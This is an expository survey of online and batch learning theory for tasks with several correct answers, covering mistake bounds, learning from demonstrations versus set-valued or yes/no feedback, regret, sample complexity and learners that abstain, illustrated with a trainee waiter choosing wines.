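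The gap is wider still for the sorting machine with an inspector and a real-valued cut-off. The adversary can make every predicted set wrong, but the single answer "rejected" is always correct because the inspector may reject any parcel. Similarly, the single answer 1 is always correct for every class that Kosoy obtains from apple tasting, since all of its hypotheses allow that label everywhere. The mistakes in those classes come entirely from the difficulty of ruling labels out.

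A correct answer of this kind can still be useless. Suppose a pedestrian wants to know whether a waiting car could reach her before she crosses the road. "The car stays where it is" is a correct answer whatever engine the car has, but she needs to know what else the driver could make it do. One answer is enough when whoever uses it also decides what happens next, as when writing code or proving a theorem.

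### Classes that need no learning

According to *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, a learner can avoid mistakes altogether exactly when, at every instance, all hypotheses in the class share at least one label. The learner then answers with a shared label each time. Otherwise, there is an instance where every label is forbidden by some hypothesis. The adversary presents that instance first and, after the learner answers, chooses the true hypothesis to be one that forbids the answer. This argument uses only the first answer, so the condition is the same whatever the learner finds out afterwards.

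A learner can make a mistake even if any two hypotheses share a label. Suppose a trainee waiter has to recommend rosé, white or red wine for the same dish each time. Exactly one of the wines does not suit the dish, so each of the three hypotheses allows a different pair. After each recommendation, the head waiter serves a suitable wine without saying whether hers was suitable. Any two of the pairs overlap, but no wine belongs to all three, so her first recommendation may be wrong. After that, she can avoid mistakes by always recommending the wine he served first. If she began with rosé and he always serves white, she will never know whether rosé was a mistake.

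Under Kosoy's rule for sets, the adversary can force two mistakes on the same class. A first prediction of all three wines is wrong under every hypothesis, and any smaller set leaves out a wine the head waiter can serve. Suppose he serves white, which leaves {white, red} and {rosé, white}. If the next prediction leaves out rosé, he serves rosé. If it includes rosé, he serves white, and the prediction is wrong because the true set may be {white, red}.

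### Learning from correct demonstrations

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this game with questions as instances and complete answers as labels. The set h(x) contains every answer to the question x that deserves full credit. For a mathematics problem this set can be enormous, because solutions differ in approach, wording and even punctuation, but any one of them is enough for full credit. For each question, the learner sees one correct answer from a demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning poses the same problem. In this stage of training, developers give a large language model prompts with one expert answer each and want it to produce good answers to new prompts.

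The learner knows a class of possible standards of correctness that includes the true one, but it knows nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. A more common assumption is that the probabilities with which the demonstrator gives each answer belong to a small known class. That assumption is much stronger, because even if only one standard of correctness were possible, there would be infinitely many ways to distribute probability over the answers it allows.

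A small class of possible demonstrators, however, always yields a small class of standards, because each demonstrator defines a standard under which an answer is correct if that demonstrator ever gives it. A learner that meets the real demonstrator's standard gives only answers that the demonstrator might have given, so if the demonstrator is always right, the learner is too. Any guarantee for small classes of standards therefore also covers small classes of demonstrators when demonstrations are always correct.

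### Counting mistakes that nobody reports

A simple learner takes a majority vote. Each surviving hypothesis votes for every label it allows, and the learner predicts the label with the most votes. Joshi and colleagues prove that this learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes. If all the survivors share a label, the learner predicts a shared label and is correct. If they share none, at least one survivor does not allow the revealed label and is eliminated. This can happen at most |H| − 1 times, because the correct hypothesis is never eliminated.

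Majority voting can come close to this many mistakes. For every d, there is a class of 2d hypotheses on which it makes at least d − 1. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses, and in every round the true hypothesis forbids the label a while all the others allow it. The true hypothesis and all but two of the other survivors allow the label b. The majority favors a, which is wrong. The adversary reveals b, and only two hypotheses drop out. After 49 rounds the learner has made 49 mistakes. In the classical game, a wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the survivors, but here most of the hypotheses that voted for a also allow b, so they stay.

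Joshi and colleagues reduce the bound to log₂|H| by giving each hypothesis a weight, which starts at 1. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each label, the learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that allow it, and it names the label with the largest total.
2. When it sees the revealed label y, it sets the weight of every hypothesis that forbids y to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining hypothesis that forbids its own answer ŷ.

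The learner doubles these weights without knowing whether ŷ was wrong. A surviving hypothesis h therefore has weight 2^m, where m is the number of mistakes the learner has made if h is true. Kosoy's Ambiguous Optimal Algorithm keeps the same counts for each hypothesis. In the example with 100 hypotheses, the true one has weight 4 after two mistakes, and 95 others remain, each with weight 1. The label a has a total weight of 95, and b has 4 + 93 = 97, so the learner switches to b and makes no more mistakes.

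The proof of the general bound compares the total weight before and after a round. Let A be the weight of the hypotheses that allow both ŷ and y, B the weight of those that allow y but not ŷ, and C the weight of those that allow ŷ but not y. The learner chose ŷ because its total was the largest, so A + C ≥ A + B and hence C ≥ B. The update removes C and doubles B. The new total is

A + 2B ≤ A + B + C,

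which is no more than the old total. The total starts at |H| and never rises. After m mistakes the true hypothesis alone weighs 2^m, so 2^m ≤ |H| and m ≤ log₂|H|.

For a class of 1,024 hypotheses, this learner makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that predicts sets may make 1,023, as it does on a row of 1,024 switches if the game is long enough. The single-answer learner's bound doesn't depend on the number of labels or how many are correct. No smaller bound can hold for all classes of a given size. When each hypothesis allows exactly one label, the game is the classical one, and the eight cut-offs without an inspector force three mistakes.

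The learner must store one weight for every hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of the class as all possible settings of a neural network that scores answers. If each parameter has 32 bits, a network with only 1,000 parameters gives 2^32,000 hypotheses. The learner would make at most 32,000 mistakes, but no computer could store that many weights.

### How maximum likelihood can fail

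Maximum likelihood, a common way to learn from demonstrations, selects the candidate model that gives the observed answers the highest probability. It works well if the candidates form a small class that contains the real demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail when only the class of standards is small, even if that class has just two members.

In their simplest example, one hypothesis allows only the answer 0 to every question, and the other allows both 0 and 1. Suppose only 0 is correct, so every demonstration is 0. The candidate models are all the ways of answering that are always correct under at least one hypothesis. To maximize the likelihood, a model has to answer 0 to the questions in its training data, but it may answer 1 to every new question because those answers do not affect the likelihood. If almost all the questions it later faces are new, almost all its answers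 can be wrong. Yet a learner could avoid every mistake without seeing any data by always answering 0, which both hypotheses allow.

Maximum likelihood can also fail without a huge number of candidates, even when each hypothesis has a single candidate that chooses uniformly among the answers the hypothesis allows. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. The true hypothesis allows 101 of them, the false one allows 100, and they have exactly one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that answer. The true hypothesis's candidate gives it with probability 1/101 and the false one's with probability 1/100, so maximum likelihood picks the false one, however many demonstrations there are. The resulting model is right 1% of the time, although repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right.

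The method goes wrong because it counts the demonstrator's habits as evidence about what is correct. A hypothesis loses likelihood for every correct answer that the demonstrator doesn't use. Joshi and colleagues still prove a weak guarantee for this one-candidate version. Given enough demonstrations, the chosen model has at least a 1/κ chance of being right on most questions, where κ is the largest number of answers that any hypothesis allows. If κ is 101, the guaranteed chance is just under 1%.

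These are worst cases, and they do not show that fine-tuned language models fail in the same way. In the example with the answers 0 and 1, nothing determines how the model answers new questions, and the likelihood does not favour 0. But a trained network's answers to new questions also depend on its architecture and earlier training, which may push it towards 0.

### Three kinds of feedback

The trainee would learn more if the head waiter commented on her recommendations. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* compares three kinds of feedback that a learner may get after naming ŷ:

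- Demonstration feedback consists of one correct label, as in the game so far.
- Mistake-known feedback consists of one correct label and a statement of whether ŷ was correct. The user of a chatbot might provide the latter.
- Set-valued feedback consists of all the correct labels.

The paper leaves out feedback limited to whether the learner's answer was right, because the adversary could then force many mistakes on a single instance. If one of 100 labels is correct, the learner may have to try the other 99 first.

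For each kind of feedback, the paper defines a dimension as the depth of the deepest tree of a particular form. Each branching point has an instance and one edge for each answer the learner might give. The edge also carries the adversary's reply to that answer, and each path ends at a hypothesis that fits all the replies along it. With set-valued feedback, the reply is exactly the set of labels that the final hypothesis allows for that instance, and this set must not contain the learner's answer. With mistake-known feedback, the reply is a single label that the final hypothesis must allow, and the final hypothesis must forbid the learner's answer. In both kinds of tree, all paths have the same length and the learner errs at every level.

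Trees for demonstration feedback also have single labels as replies, but the final hypothesis may allow some of the learner's answers, and paths may differ in length. The dimension is the largest d for which some tree guarantees at least d mistakes on every path. The adversary needs the extra freedom in these trees because it can wait to decide whether an answer was right. When the learner is told immediately that its answer was right, the round only gives it information, so the adversary gains nothing.

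With mistake-known or set-valued feedback, the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee over N rounds is the smaller of the dimension and N. To achieve it, the learner chooses the answer that, if wrong, leaves the surviving hypotheses with the smallest worst-case dimension. Every wrong answer lowers the dimension, as in Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. At dimension zero, the surviving hypotheses share a label at every instance, and the learner gives that label. With demonstration feedback, the learner must also count its mistakes separately for each hypothesis.

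Extra information cannot increase the number of mistakes, so for every finite class

set-valued dimension ≤ mistake-known dimension ≤ demonstration dimension ≤ log₂|H|.

The last inequality follows from Joshi and colleagues' algorithm. If every hypothesis allows exactly one label, all three dimensions equal the Littlestone dimension L, but in other classes they can differ greatly.

For example, a learner might take a test with n true-or-false questions. It may answer each question with "true", "false", or a complete answer key for the test, and both the correct word and the correct key count as right. With set-valued feedback, the learner sees the key after the first question, so it makes at most one mistake. If the teacher shows only the correct word, an adversary can make all n answers wrong by announcing the opposite of the learner's word or, if the learner wrote out a key, the opposite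 of that key's entry for the current question. Telling the learner that each answer was wrong does not help, because it can already infer this from the word shown.

In other classes, whether the trainee can succeed depends on being told about mistakes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can describe with a long menu and the same three wines. Suppose that rosé suits every dish, and that each dish also suits either white or red, but not both. The class has one hypothesis for each way of assigning white or red to the dishes. The trainee can avoid all mistakes by always recommending rosé, but would have no hope of predicting the full set of wines that suit each dish. Now add one hypothesis under which white and red suit every dish and rosé suits none.

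If the head waiter comments on her recommendations, the trainee starts with rosé. She keeps recommending it if he approves and switches permanently to white if he doesn't, so she makes at most one mistake.

Suppose instead that he serves just one suitable wine with each dish, and never rosé. If the trainee recommends rosé for a new dish, he serves white or red, and she has made a mistake if the added hypothesis is true. If she recommends white or red, he serves the other, and she has made a mistake if rosé suits everything. She can never tell from the wines he serves which is true. Each new dish therefore adds a mistake under one of the two possibilities, and after 10,000 dishes she has made at least 5,000 mistakes under one of them. She can guarantee at most 5,000 under either by alternating between rosé and white on new dishes, repeating the served wine when a dish returns, and recommending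 only rosé if he ever serves it. Adding one hypothesis has raised the mistake bound from zero to half the number of rounds. Hanneke and colleagues use the class to prove a similar gap for randomly drawn data.

The three dimensions compare as follows:

| Class | Set-valued | Mistake-known | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dish, exactly one of three wines unsuitable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True-or-false test with n questions | 1 | n | n |
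| Menu of d dishes, including the added hypothesis | 1 | 1 | d/2, rounded up |

For demonstration feedback, the dimension is an upper bound on the learner's mistakes in a game of any length, but the adversary may need more rounds than the dimension to force that many mistakes. With a menu of three dishes, the dimension is 2. But in a game of two rounds, the trainee can recommend rosé for the first dish and, if the head waiter serves white or red, recommend white for the next new dish. The rosé can only be wrong under the added hypothesis, and the white can only be wrong if rosé suits everything, so she makes at most one mistake.

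*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* states that the exact bound here is also the smaller of the dimension and N, which would give two mistakes in this game. In the proof, the adversary follows its tree for only as many rounds as the dimension, but the paths can be longer. If the dimension is finite, it is the exact bound once N is large enough for the adversary to finish a path. If the dimension is infinite, the adversary can force any number of mistakes in a long enough game, but not necessarily one in every round. On an endless menu, the exact bound is N/2, rounded up.

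## Learning when no hypothesis fits or the data come as a batch

The guarantees for sets and for single answers assume that some hypothesis in the class fits all the data. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such hypothesis, and the learner instead tries to keep its regret low.

Kosoy does not consider this setting in her work on predicting sets. In the classical game, a learner can give more weight to hypotheses that have made fewer mistakes, because the revealed label shows which of them were right. When hypotheses allow several labels, the revealed label still counts against a hypothesis that forbids it, but it does not distinguish the right hypothesis from one that allows too many labels.

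### Three wines and three kinds of feedback

For learners that give a single answer, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* has results for the agnostic case. In each round, the adversary picks an instance x, a set S of correct labels and one label y from S. The learner names a label ŷ and errs if ŷ is not in S. The sets no longer have to come from any hypothesis, and a hypothesis counts as wrong whenever h(x) differs from S. So

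regret = (rounds with ŷ ∉ S) − (rounds with h(x) ≠ S, for the best h in H).

The learner may randomize, in which case the regret is an average.

The trainee waiter again has one dish and three hypotheses, each of which allows a different pair of wines. She can limit herself to one mistake if one hypothesis is true throughout, but in this case the suitable wines can change from night to night.

With demonstration feedback, she sees only the wine that the head waiter serves, which the adversary picks at random each night with equal probabilities. Her recommendations can depend on the wines she has seen but not on the hidden sets, so the adversary can work out how often she will recommend each wine on average. Suppose she recommends rosé most often, and so on at least N/3 nights. The adversary then makes rosé the only suitable wine on nights when the head waiter serves it, and makes both white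 and red suitable on all other nights.

Each night, rosé is wrong with probability 2/3, while white and red are each wrong with probability 1/3. The trainee therefore makes at least N/3 + ⅓ · N/3 = 4N/9 mistakes on average. The hypothesis {white, red} is wrong only when the head waiter serves rosé, which happens on N/3 nights on average. Her regret is therefore at least N/9, or 100 mistakes in 900 nights. If she had favored white or red, the adversary would have built the sets around that wine instead, and she would have seen the same random sequence.

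This adversary also defeats a learner that predicts sets, if we keep Kosoy's rule for a correct prediction and count the hypotheses' mistakes as above. This calculation comes from neither paper. The adversary chooses at random which wine to build the sets around. A prediction of one wine is correct only if the head waiter serves it, which has probability 1/3. A prediction of a pair is correct only if the pair is the suitable one for the adversary's choice and the waiter serves one of its two wines, which has probability 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9. A prediction of all three wines or none is always wrong. The learner therefore errs on at least 2N/3 nights on average and the best hypothesis on at most N/3, so the average regret is at least N/3. An agnostic theory for sets will need another benchmark, more feedback or a restriction on the classes.

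With set-valued feedback, the trainee can keep her regret to at most log₂3, about 1.6, however long the game lasts. To do this, she gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(her mistakes − its mistakes) and recommends each wine with probability proportional to the total weight of the hypotheses that allow it.

On the first night every weight is 1, so she picks each wine with probability 1/3. Suppose rosé and white are suitable. If she recommended red, the weight of {rosé, white} doubles and the total rises from 3 to 4. If she recommended rosé or white, the weights of the other two hypotheses halve and the total falls to 2. The expected total is therefore 8/3. On every later night, the expected total stays the same or falls. If her regret against some hypothesis is r, the weight of that hypothesis is 2^r. Since the expected total is at most 3, her expected regret is at most log₂3.

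For classes in which each hypothesis allows one label, regret grows at least like √N. The trainee can do better because the comparison favors her. A hypothesis is wrong as soon as one wine is out of place, but she needs only one suitable wine. The same algorithm guarantees a regret of at most log₂|H| for any finite class in which

2 · |h′(x) \ h(x)| ≤ |h(x)|

for all hypotheses h and h′ and every x. In words, the labels that h′ adds to those of h number at most half of the labels that h allows. For other classes, the paper proves a bound of order √(D·N·log N), where D is the class's dimension for set-valued feedback.

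Mistake-known feedback lies between the two. If the dimension D for this feedback is finite, regret is at most of order √(D·|Y|·N·log N), which grows more slowly than N.

To prove the bound, the paper builds a large collection of experts. Each expert runs the optimal algorithm for realizable data on a different group of at most D rounds and treats every round in its group as a mistake. One group contains exactly the rounds where the algorithm errs when it sees only data that the best hypothesis fits. The expert with this group makes at most D more mistakes than the best hypothesis. The learner then has to find a good expert. This is a bandit problem because the learner finds out whether the label it predicted was correct, but nothing definite about most labels that other experts recommended. The bound therefore depends on the number of labels.

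For the three wines, a smaller collection of four experts is enough. Three each recommend the same wine every night, and the fourth picks at random. The paper uses the bandit algorithm EXP4, which keeps the regret below about 535 over 10,000 nights with these experts. Without the head waiter's comments, the adversary can force a regret of more than 1,100.

### What the benchmark measures

Joshi and colleagues define regret differently. Their benchmark is the hypothesis that forbids the fewest demonstrated labels, and they count the learner's answer as wrong if that hypothesis forbids it. If the trainee recommends wines at random against the adversary with the random wines, each hypothesis forbids her recommendation on about a third of the nights and the served wine about as often. Her regret under this definition is therefore only of order √N, even though she recommends exactly as many unsuitable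 wines as before.

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* objects that the hypothesis fitting the demonstrations best may allow many wrong labels. For example, suppose we add the hypothesis that all three wines are always suitable. It fits whatever wine is served, so it becomes the benchmark, and every recommendation counts as correct.

One could also keep the true sets but count a hypothesis as wrong only when it allows a label outside S. The paper rejects this because it makes the adversary too powerful. In its example there are 100 labels and two hypotheses, one allowing only label 1 and the other only label 2. The adversary secretly picks 1 or 2 for the whole game. In each round, the correct labels are the chosen one and a random one from 3 to 100, and the adversary demonstrates the random one. One hypothesis is never counted as wrong, but the learner cannot tell which from the demonstrations,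 so it errs in at least half of the rounds on average. Under the paper's definition, both hypotheses are wrong in every round because each misses a correct label, so the learner has no positive regret.

However, requiring an exact match can make the benchmark too easy. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with a single hypothesis that allows the labels 1 and 2, when only 1 is ever correct. The hypothesis counts as wrong every time, although a learner that always answered 1 would never err. Even a learner that was always wrong would have zero regret. Low regret therefore implies few mistakes only if some hypothesis gives the exact set of correct labels most of the time.

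### From rounds to samples

Many learners receive their training data all at once. The usual model for this, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, replaces the adversary's choice of instances with independent draws from a fixed distribution. After m examples, the learner outputs a predictor, whose error is the probability that it answers a new instance wrongly. The goal is an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

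Any online learner with a good mistake bound can also learn from a batch. We run it through the m examples and save the predictor it would use in each round. For each new instance, we pick one of the saved predictors at random. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* shows that if the online learner makes at most M mistakes, on the order of (M + log(1/(εδ)))/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,024 hypotheses, Joshi and colleagues' weighted vote makes at most ten mistakes, so fewer than 9,000 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. The conversion also works for infinite classes if their online dimension is finite.

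Batch learning does not require a finite online dimension. The class of real-valued cut-offs for the sorting machine has an infinite online dimension but is easy to learn from randomly drawn parcels. Hanneke and colleagues therefore ask which classes can be learned from random samples when each instance has at most ℓ correct labels. They compare learning from full sets, from demonstrations, and from yes/no checks, in which the learner proposes one label per training instance and finds out only whether it is correct.

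For finitely many labels, full sets and yes/no checks can teach the same classes. The test is a generalized Natarajan dimension d. It is the largest number of instances for which

- each instance has a family of possible sets with no label in common, and
- for every way of picking one set per instance, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those sets.

On such instances, knowing some of the sets does not help determine the others, and no single answer is certain to be correct. A class is learnable if and only if d is finite. For example, suppose each hypothesis uses at most r intervals on a line to label points "inside" or "outside", and both labels are correct at an interval's endpoints. Then d is 2r.

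A learner needs about d/ε full sets, up to logarithmic factors. The bound for yes/no checks is |Y| times larger, because the learner proposes labels at random and picks any particular one with probability 1/|Y|.

### The label that the demonstrator never shows

Learning from demonstrations can fail where a single check would succeed. Hanneke and colleagues show this with the class from the long-menu example, where an adversary choosing the dishes could make the trainee err half of the time. She can still fail when the orders are random.

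Suppose the menu has a million dishes, and guests order each with equal probability. For each dish, a coin toss picks white or red, and the head waiter always serves that wine. With probability 2/3, the suitable wines for each dish are the one the coin picked and rosé. With probability 1/3, the added hypothesis is true, so white and red suit every dish and rosé suits none. The head waiter serves the same wines in both cases, so the trainee cannot tell which case holds.

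For a dish she has not seen, rosé is wrong with probability 1/3. White is wrong if the added hypothesis is false and the coin picked red, which has probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. The same is true of red, so no recommendation is better than another. After 10,000 demonstrations, 99% of orders are still for dishes she has not seen, so her average error is at least 33%. If the menu is infinite, no number of demonstrations is enough, because one can always spread the orders over more dishes.

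One full set would settle the matter, since it either includes rosé or does not. Asking once whether rosé suits a dish would also settle it. Either way, she never has to learn which dishes go with red.

### Why intersections decide

In the menu example, two hypotheses fit the same demonstrations, and for each dish the served wine is the only one that is correct under both. To be right under both hypotheses, the trainee would have to know the served wine for every dish, which means learning the results of a million coin tosses.

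Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a general test. The intersection of any group of up to ℓ + 1 hypotheses is a new, possibly partial hypothesis that allows only the labels they all allow. A class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of all these intersections is learnable from full sets.

For one half of the proof, suppose a learner succeeds with demonstrations, and we show it only labels from the intersection of a group of hypotheses. These labels are valid demonstrations for every hypothesis in the group, so the learner's predictor must have an error of at most ε under each one. The predictor therefore answers outside the intersection with probability at most (ℓ + 1)ε.

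Groups of ℓ + 1 are large enough. If several sets, each with at most ℓ labels, have no label in common, we can pick one of them and, for each of its labels, another set that lacks that label. This gives at most ℓ + 1 sets with no label in common. With the pairs of wines, ℓ is 2 and all three pairs are needed.

The learner uses about half of the demonstrations to select candidate hypotheses so that groups of ℓ + 1 candidates usually have a label in common. A group with no common label is said to conflict. Suppose that at some instance, every possible answer is wrong under at least a share ν of the candidates. If we draw ℓ + 1 candidates at random, the first allows at most ℓ labels, and each of the others rules out a different one of those labels with probability at least ν. The group therefore conflicts with probability at least ν^ℓ.

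So if every group conflicts on at most a share θ of the instances, some randomized predictor has an error of at most θ^(1/ℓ) under every candidate. For this bound to be ε, θ must be ε^ℓ, which takes about ε^(−ℓ) demonstrations, times the dimension of the intersection class and some logarithmic factors. For an error of 1%, ε^(−ℓ) is 100 if each instance has one correct label, 10,000 if it can have two, and a million if it can have three.

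The paper is a preprint. Its authors say they themselves proved the results on full sets and yes/no checks for finitely many labels, and developed the other results with the help of Claude and ChatGPT. The arguments above are short enough to check by hand, but the full proofs are much longer.

### A class that needs so many demonstrations

The exponent ℓ is necessary. For ℓ = 2, Hanneke and colleagues' construction amounts to a grid, say 100 by 100, on which almost every point has two correct labels, 1 and 2. A coin toss decides each point's main label, which is always correct. The other label is also correct unless it is a 1 in one hidden column or a 2 in one hidden row.

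The demonstrator always shows the main label, so the learner learns nothing about the hidden column or row. At a new point, the answer 1 is wrong only if the point lies in the hidden column and its main label is 2, which has probability 1/100 · 1/2 = 0.5%. The answer 2 has the same probability of being wrong. To get the average error down to 0.1%, the learner must have seen 80% of the points, which takes about 16,000 random draws.

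With full sets, the learner can wait for a point where only 2 is correct, which takes 200 examples on average. That point must lie in the hidden column, so from then on the learner answers 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else. It can then be wrong only where the hidden column and row cross, which is one point in 10,000.

Halving the target error ε doubles the number of columns and rows, which quadruples the number of points the learner must see. With ℓ labels the grid has ℓ dimensions, so the number of points grows like ε^(−ℓ).

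This is a worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues describe other classes of similar dimension that need only about 1/ε demonstrations. The worst case is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' result that about log₂|H|/ε demonstrations are enough for a finite class, because log₂|H| is more than 10,000 here, as there are 2^10,000 ways to assign main labels to the grid.

### No limit on the number of correct answers

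A theorem can have any number of valid proofs, so there may be no limit ℓ. Hanneke and colleagues show that without such a limit, no dimension of the familiar kind, with finite witnesses, can separate the learnable classes from the others, whether the learner sees full sets or demonstrations. A dimension has finite witnesses if, whenever it is at least n for a class, finitely many hypotheses from the class are enough to show this. Littlestone's trees are such witnesses.

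The proof starts from a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, …, each with a separate block of instances. Each hypothesis in H_j forbids one of j + 2 labels at every instance in that class's block and allows the rest. None of these classes is learnable, because the forbidden label at a new instance can be any of the j + 2 labels, but a random guess is wrong with probability only 1/(j + 2).

Suppose some dimension with finite witnesses were infinite exactly for the unlearnable classes. Each H_j would then contain a finite subclass of dimension at least j. The union of these subclasses would have infinite dimension, so it would be unlearnable. But this contradicts the fact that a learner can learn the union. For any target error, random guessing is good enough on all but finitely many blocks, and the learner can learn the remaining blocks from examples.

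The theorem shows that no single number of this kind can distinguish the learnable classes from the unlearnable ones. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a separate dimension for each level of accuracy could do so when every set of correct labels is finite.

### Random samples that no hypothesis fits

In the agnostic version of the batch problem, the benchmark is the smallest probability, over all hypotheses h, that h(x) differs from the set of correct labels. With finitely many labels, any class that is learnable from full sets or yes/no checks when a hypothesis fits is also learnable when none does, but the learner needs a larger sample. For full sets, the sample size grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

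Learning from demonstrations is not robust in this way. In the example with a single dish and three possible pairs of wines, every learner's error can exceed the benchmark by at least 1/9, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. As in the online game, this is because the same demonstrations are consistent with sets that require different answers.

Hanneke and colleagues also determine when agnostic learning from demonstrations is possible for classes that contain two single-label hypotheses that disagree everywhere. A certain dimension of the class must be finite, and the class must meet a compatibility condition. The condition is that whenever a hypothesis allows several labels at an instance, those labels include every label that another hypothesis gives as the only correct one there.

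For one dish, the class {rosé}, {white}, {rosé, white} meets the condition. Adding {rosé, red} violates it, because this set leaves out white. Suppose the head waiter serves white on 40% of nights, and rosé and red on 30% each. In one case, only white might be suitable on the nights he serves it, while rosé and red are both suitable on the others. Rosé is then the best recommendation, with an error of 40%, against 60% for white. In a second case, only the wine he serves might be suitable each night. White is then best, with an error of 60%, against 70% for rosé. The trainee cannot tell these cases apart, and even the best random mixture of white and rosé exceeds the benchmark by about 7 percentage points in at least one of them.

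### Choosing what to ask for

For batch learning with finitely many labels, the results compare as follows. All of them assume independent draws from a fixed distribution.

| Feedback | Condition for learning when a hypothesis fits | Examples needed for error ε | When no hypothesis fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sets | The class has finite dimension | About 1/ε | The same classes remain learnable |
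| Yes/no checks | The class has finite dimension | About 1/ε, with an extra factor of up to the number of labels | The same classes remain learnable |
| Demonstrations | The class of intersections has finite dimension | Up to about ε^(−ℓ) | Learning can fail even with three hypotheses and one instance |

Someone who already has many demonstrations from one source may therefore gain more from a few checks than from further demonstrations. The checks should cover labels that the demonstrator doesn't use, since asking whether a served wine was suitable reveals nothing new. One check is enough in the menu example only because rosé suits either every dish or none and the answer is reliable. The learner needs more checks in other classes or when the checker is unreliable.

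An assumption about the demonstrator can sometimes replace the checks. If the trainee knew that the head waiter picks rosé at random at least 1% of the time whenever it is suitable, 300 dishes without rosé would be strong evidence that it doesn't suit them all, since this would happen less than 5% of the time if it did. Demonstrations are so weak in Hanneke and colleagues' results because the guarantees hold for every demonstrator, including one who avoids rosé out of habit.

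When a task has very many correct answers, as writing an essay or a program does, ℓ is enormous and the bound ε^(−ℓ) is useless. Joshi and colleagues' bound of about log₂|H|/ε is more useful here because it does not depend on ℓ, but it requires a finite class in which one hypothesis is exactly right. If users also report whether the system's own answers were acceptable, the mistake-known bound limits regret even when no hypothesis is right and an adversary picks the questions. That bound grows with the square root of the number of possible answers, so it helps when there are only a few options but is of little use for free text.

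## Abstaining when the surviving hypotheses disagree

A learner that cannot tell which answer is right could also decline to answer. A fraud detector can pass a doubtful card payment to an analyst, and a self-driving car can hand control to its driver. A learner that hands over too many cases is of little use, so researchers ask how often it has to abstain to avoid mistakes. Most of their results are for the classical game, in which every instance has exactly one correct label.

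### Never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a form of learning, KWIK for short, in which the learner may abstain but must not err. In each round, the adversary picks an instance, and the learner either predicts the label or answers "I don't know". It sees the label only if it abstains. The number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound, whatever instances the adversary picks. (For numerical outputs, a prediction has to be accurate to within ε, and the learner may break this rule with probability at most δ over the whole run.)

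The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a confident guess can stop a learner from exploring. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a traveller chooses repeatedly among three routes and observes the cost of each road she uses. She starts with the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula to what she has seen. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for both other routes, so she never leaves the middle one, although the top route costs only 12. If she had worked out which costs her observations determine, she would have noticed that the top route's cost was still unknown and tried that route.

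For a finite class H, the learner can predict when all surviving hypotheses agree and abstain otherwise. Whenever they disagree, the revealed label eliminates at least one of them, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It does not need to see the other labels, because they would not eliminate any hypothesis.

With 1,024 hypotheses, the learner abstains at most 1,023 times, and some classes require that many abstentions. Suppose one of 1,024 lockers holds a prize. An adversary that opens the empty lockers first forces 1,023 abstentions, because the learner can't be certain whether the next locker is empty until only one is left. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, and a learner that always answers "empty" makes at most one here.

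The gap between mistakes and abstentions can also be exponential in the number of features. Suppose an instance has n yes/no features, and its label is 1 if all the features in some unknown subset are present. A learner that is allowed to err can learn with at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against roughly a million abstentions. The best mistake bound is never larger than the best abstention bound, because a KWIK learner could guess each time it would have abstained, and each guess adds at most one mistake.

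Some infinite classes, however, require few abstentions. If the label is the distance from an unknown point in the plane, three abstentions are enough, because the distances from three points that are not on one line determine the unknown point's location. Noise increases the number of abstentions needed. To learn a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' algorithm abstains 738 times.

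### Allowing a few mistakes

A learner that may make even one mistake can abstain far less often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allow up to k mistakes and reveal the label after every round. With 1,024 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, their learner counts how many surviving hypotheses support the less popular label. If at least √1,024 = 32 do, it abstains, and the revealed label eliminates at least 32 hypotheses. Otherwise, it predicts the more popular label. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and the learner can then predict only when they all agree.

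This takes at most 2√|H| = 64 abstentions. Adjusting the threshold during the game reduces the number to about √(2|H|), or 45. For k mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues prove a bound of

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. They relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with a single egg has to try the floors one by one, but a second egg allows larger steps at first.

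Counting hypotheses becomes impractical when the class is large, so Sayedi and colleagues also look for shortcuts. One applies to a patient who may be allergic to any of 20 ingredients and reacts to any dish containing at least one harmful ingredient. There are about a million possible sets of harmful ingredients, but the learner only needs to list the ingredients it knows to be harmful or safe. If the list doesn't determine whether the patient will react and the dish has exactly one unlisted ingredient, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If the dish has two or more unlisted ingredients, the learner predicts a reaction. If no reaction follows, all of them are safe.

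Each mistake therefore settles at least two ingredients, and each abstention settles one. A learner that makes M mistakes can abstain at most 20 − 2M times. An adversary can force 20 mistakes on a learner that must always answer, so the new learner's worst case is strictly better if an abstention is penalized less than a mistake.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

A bound based on |H| can be far too pessimistic for a particular class, as in the locker example. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) allow the learner at most k mistakes and count the rounds in which it errs or abstains. They give the exact bound on this count for every class with two labels when the learner is deterministic.

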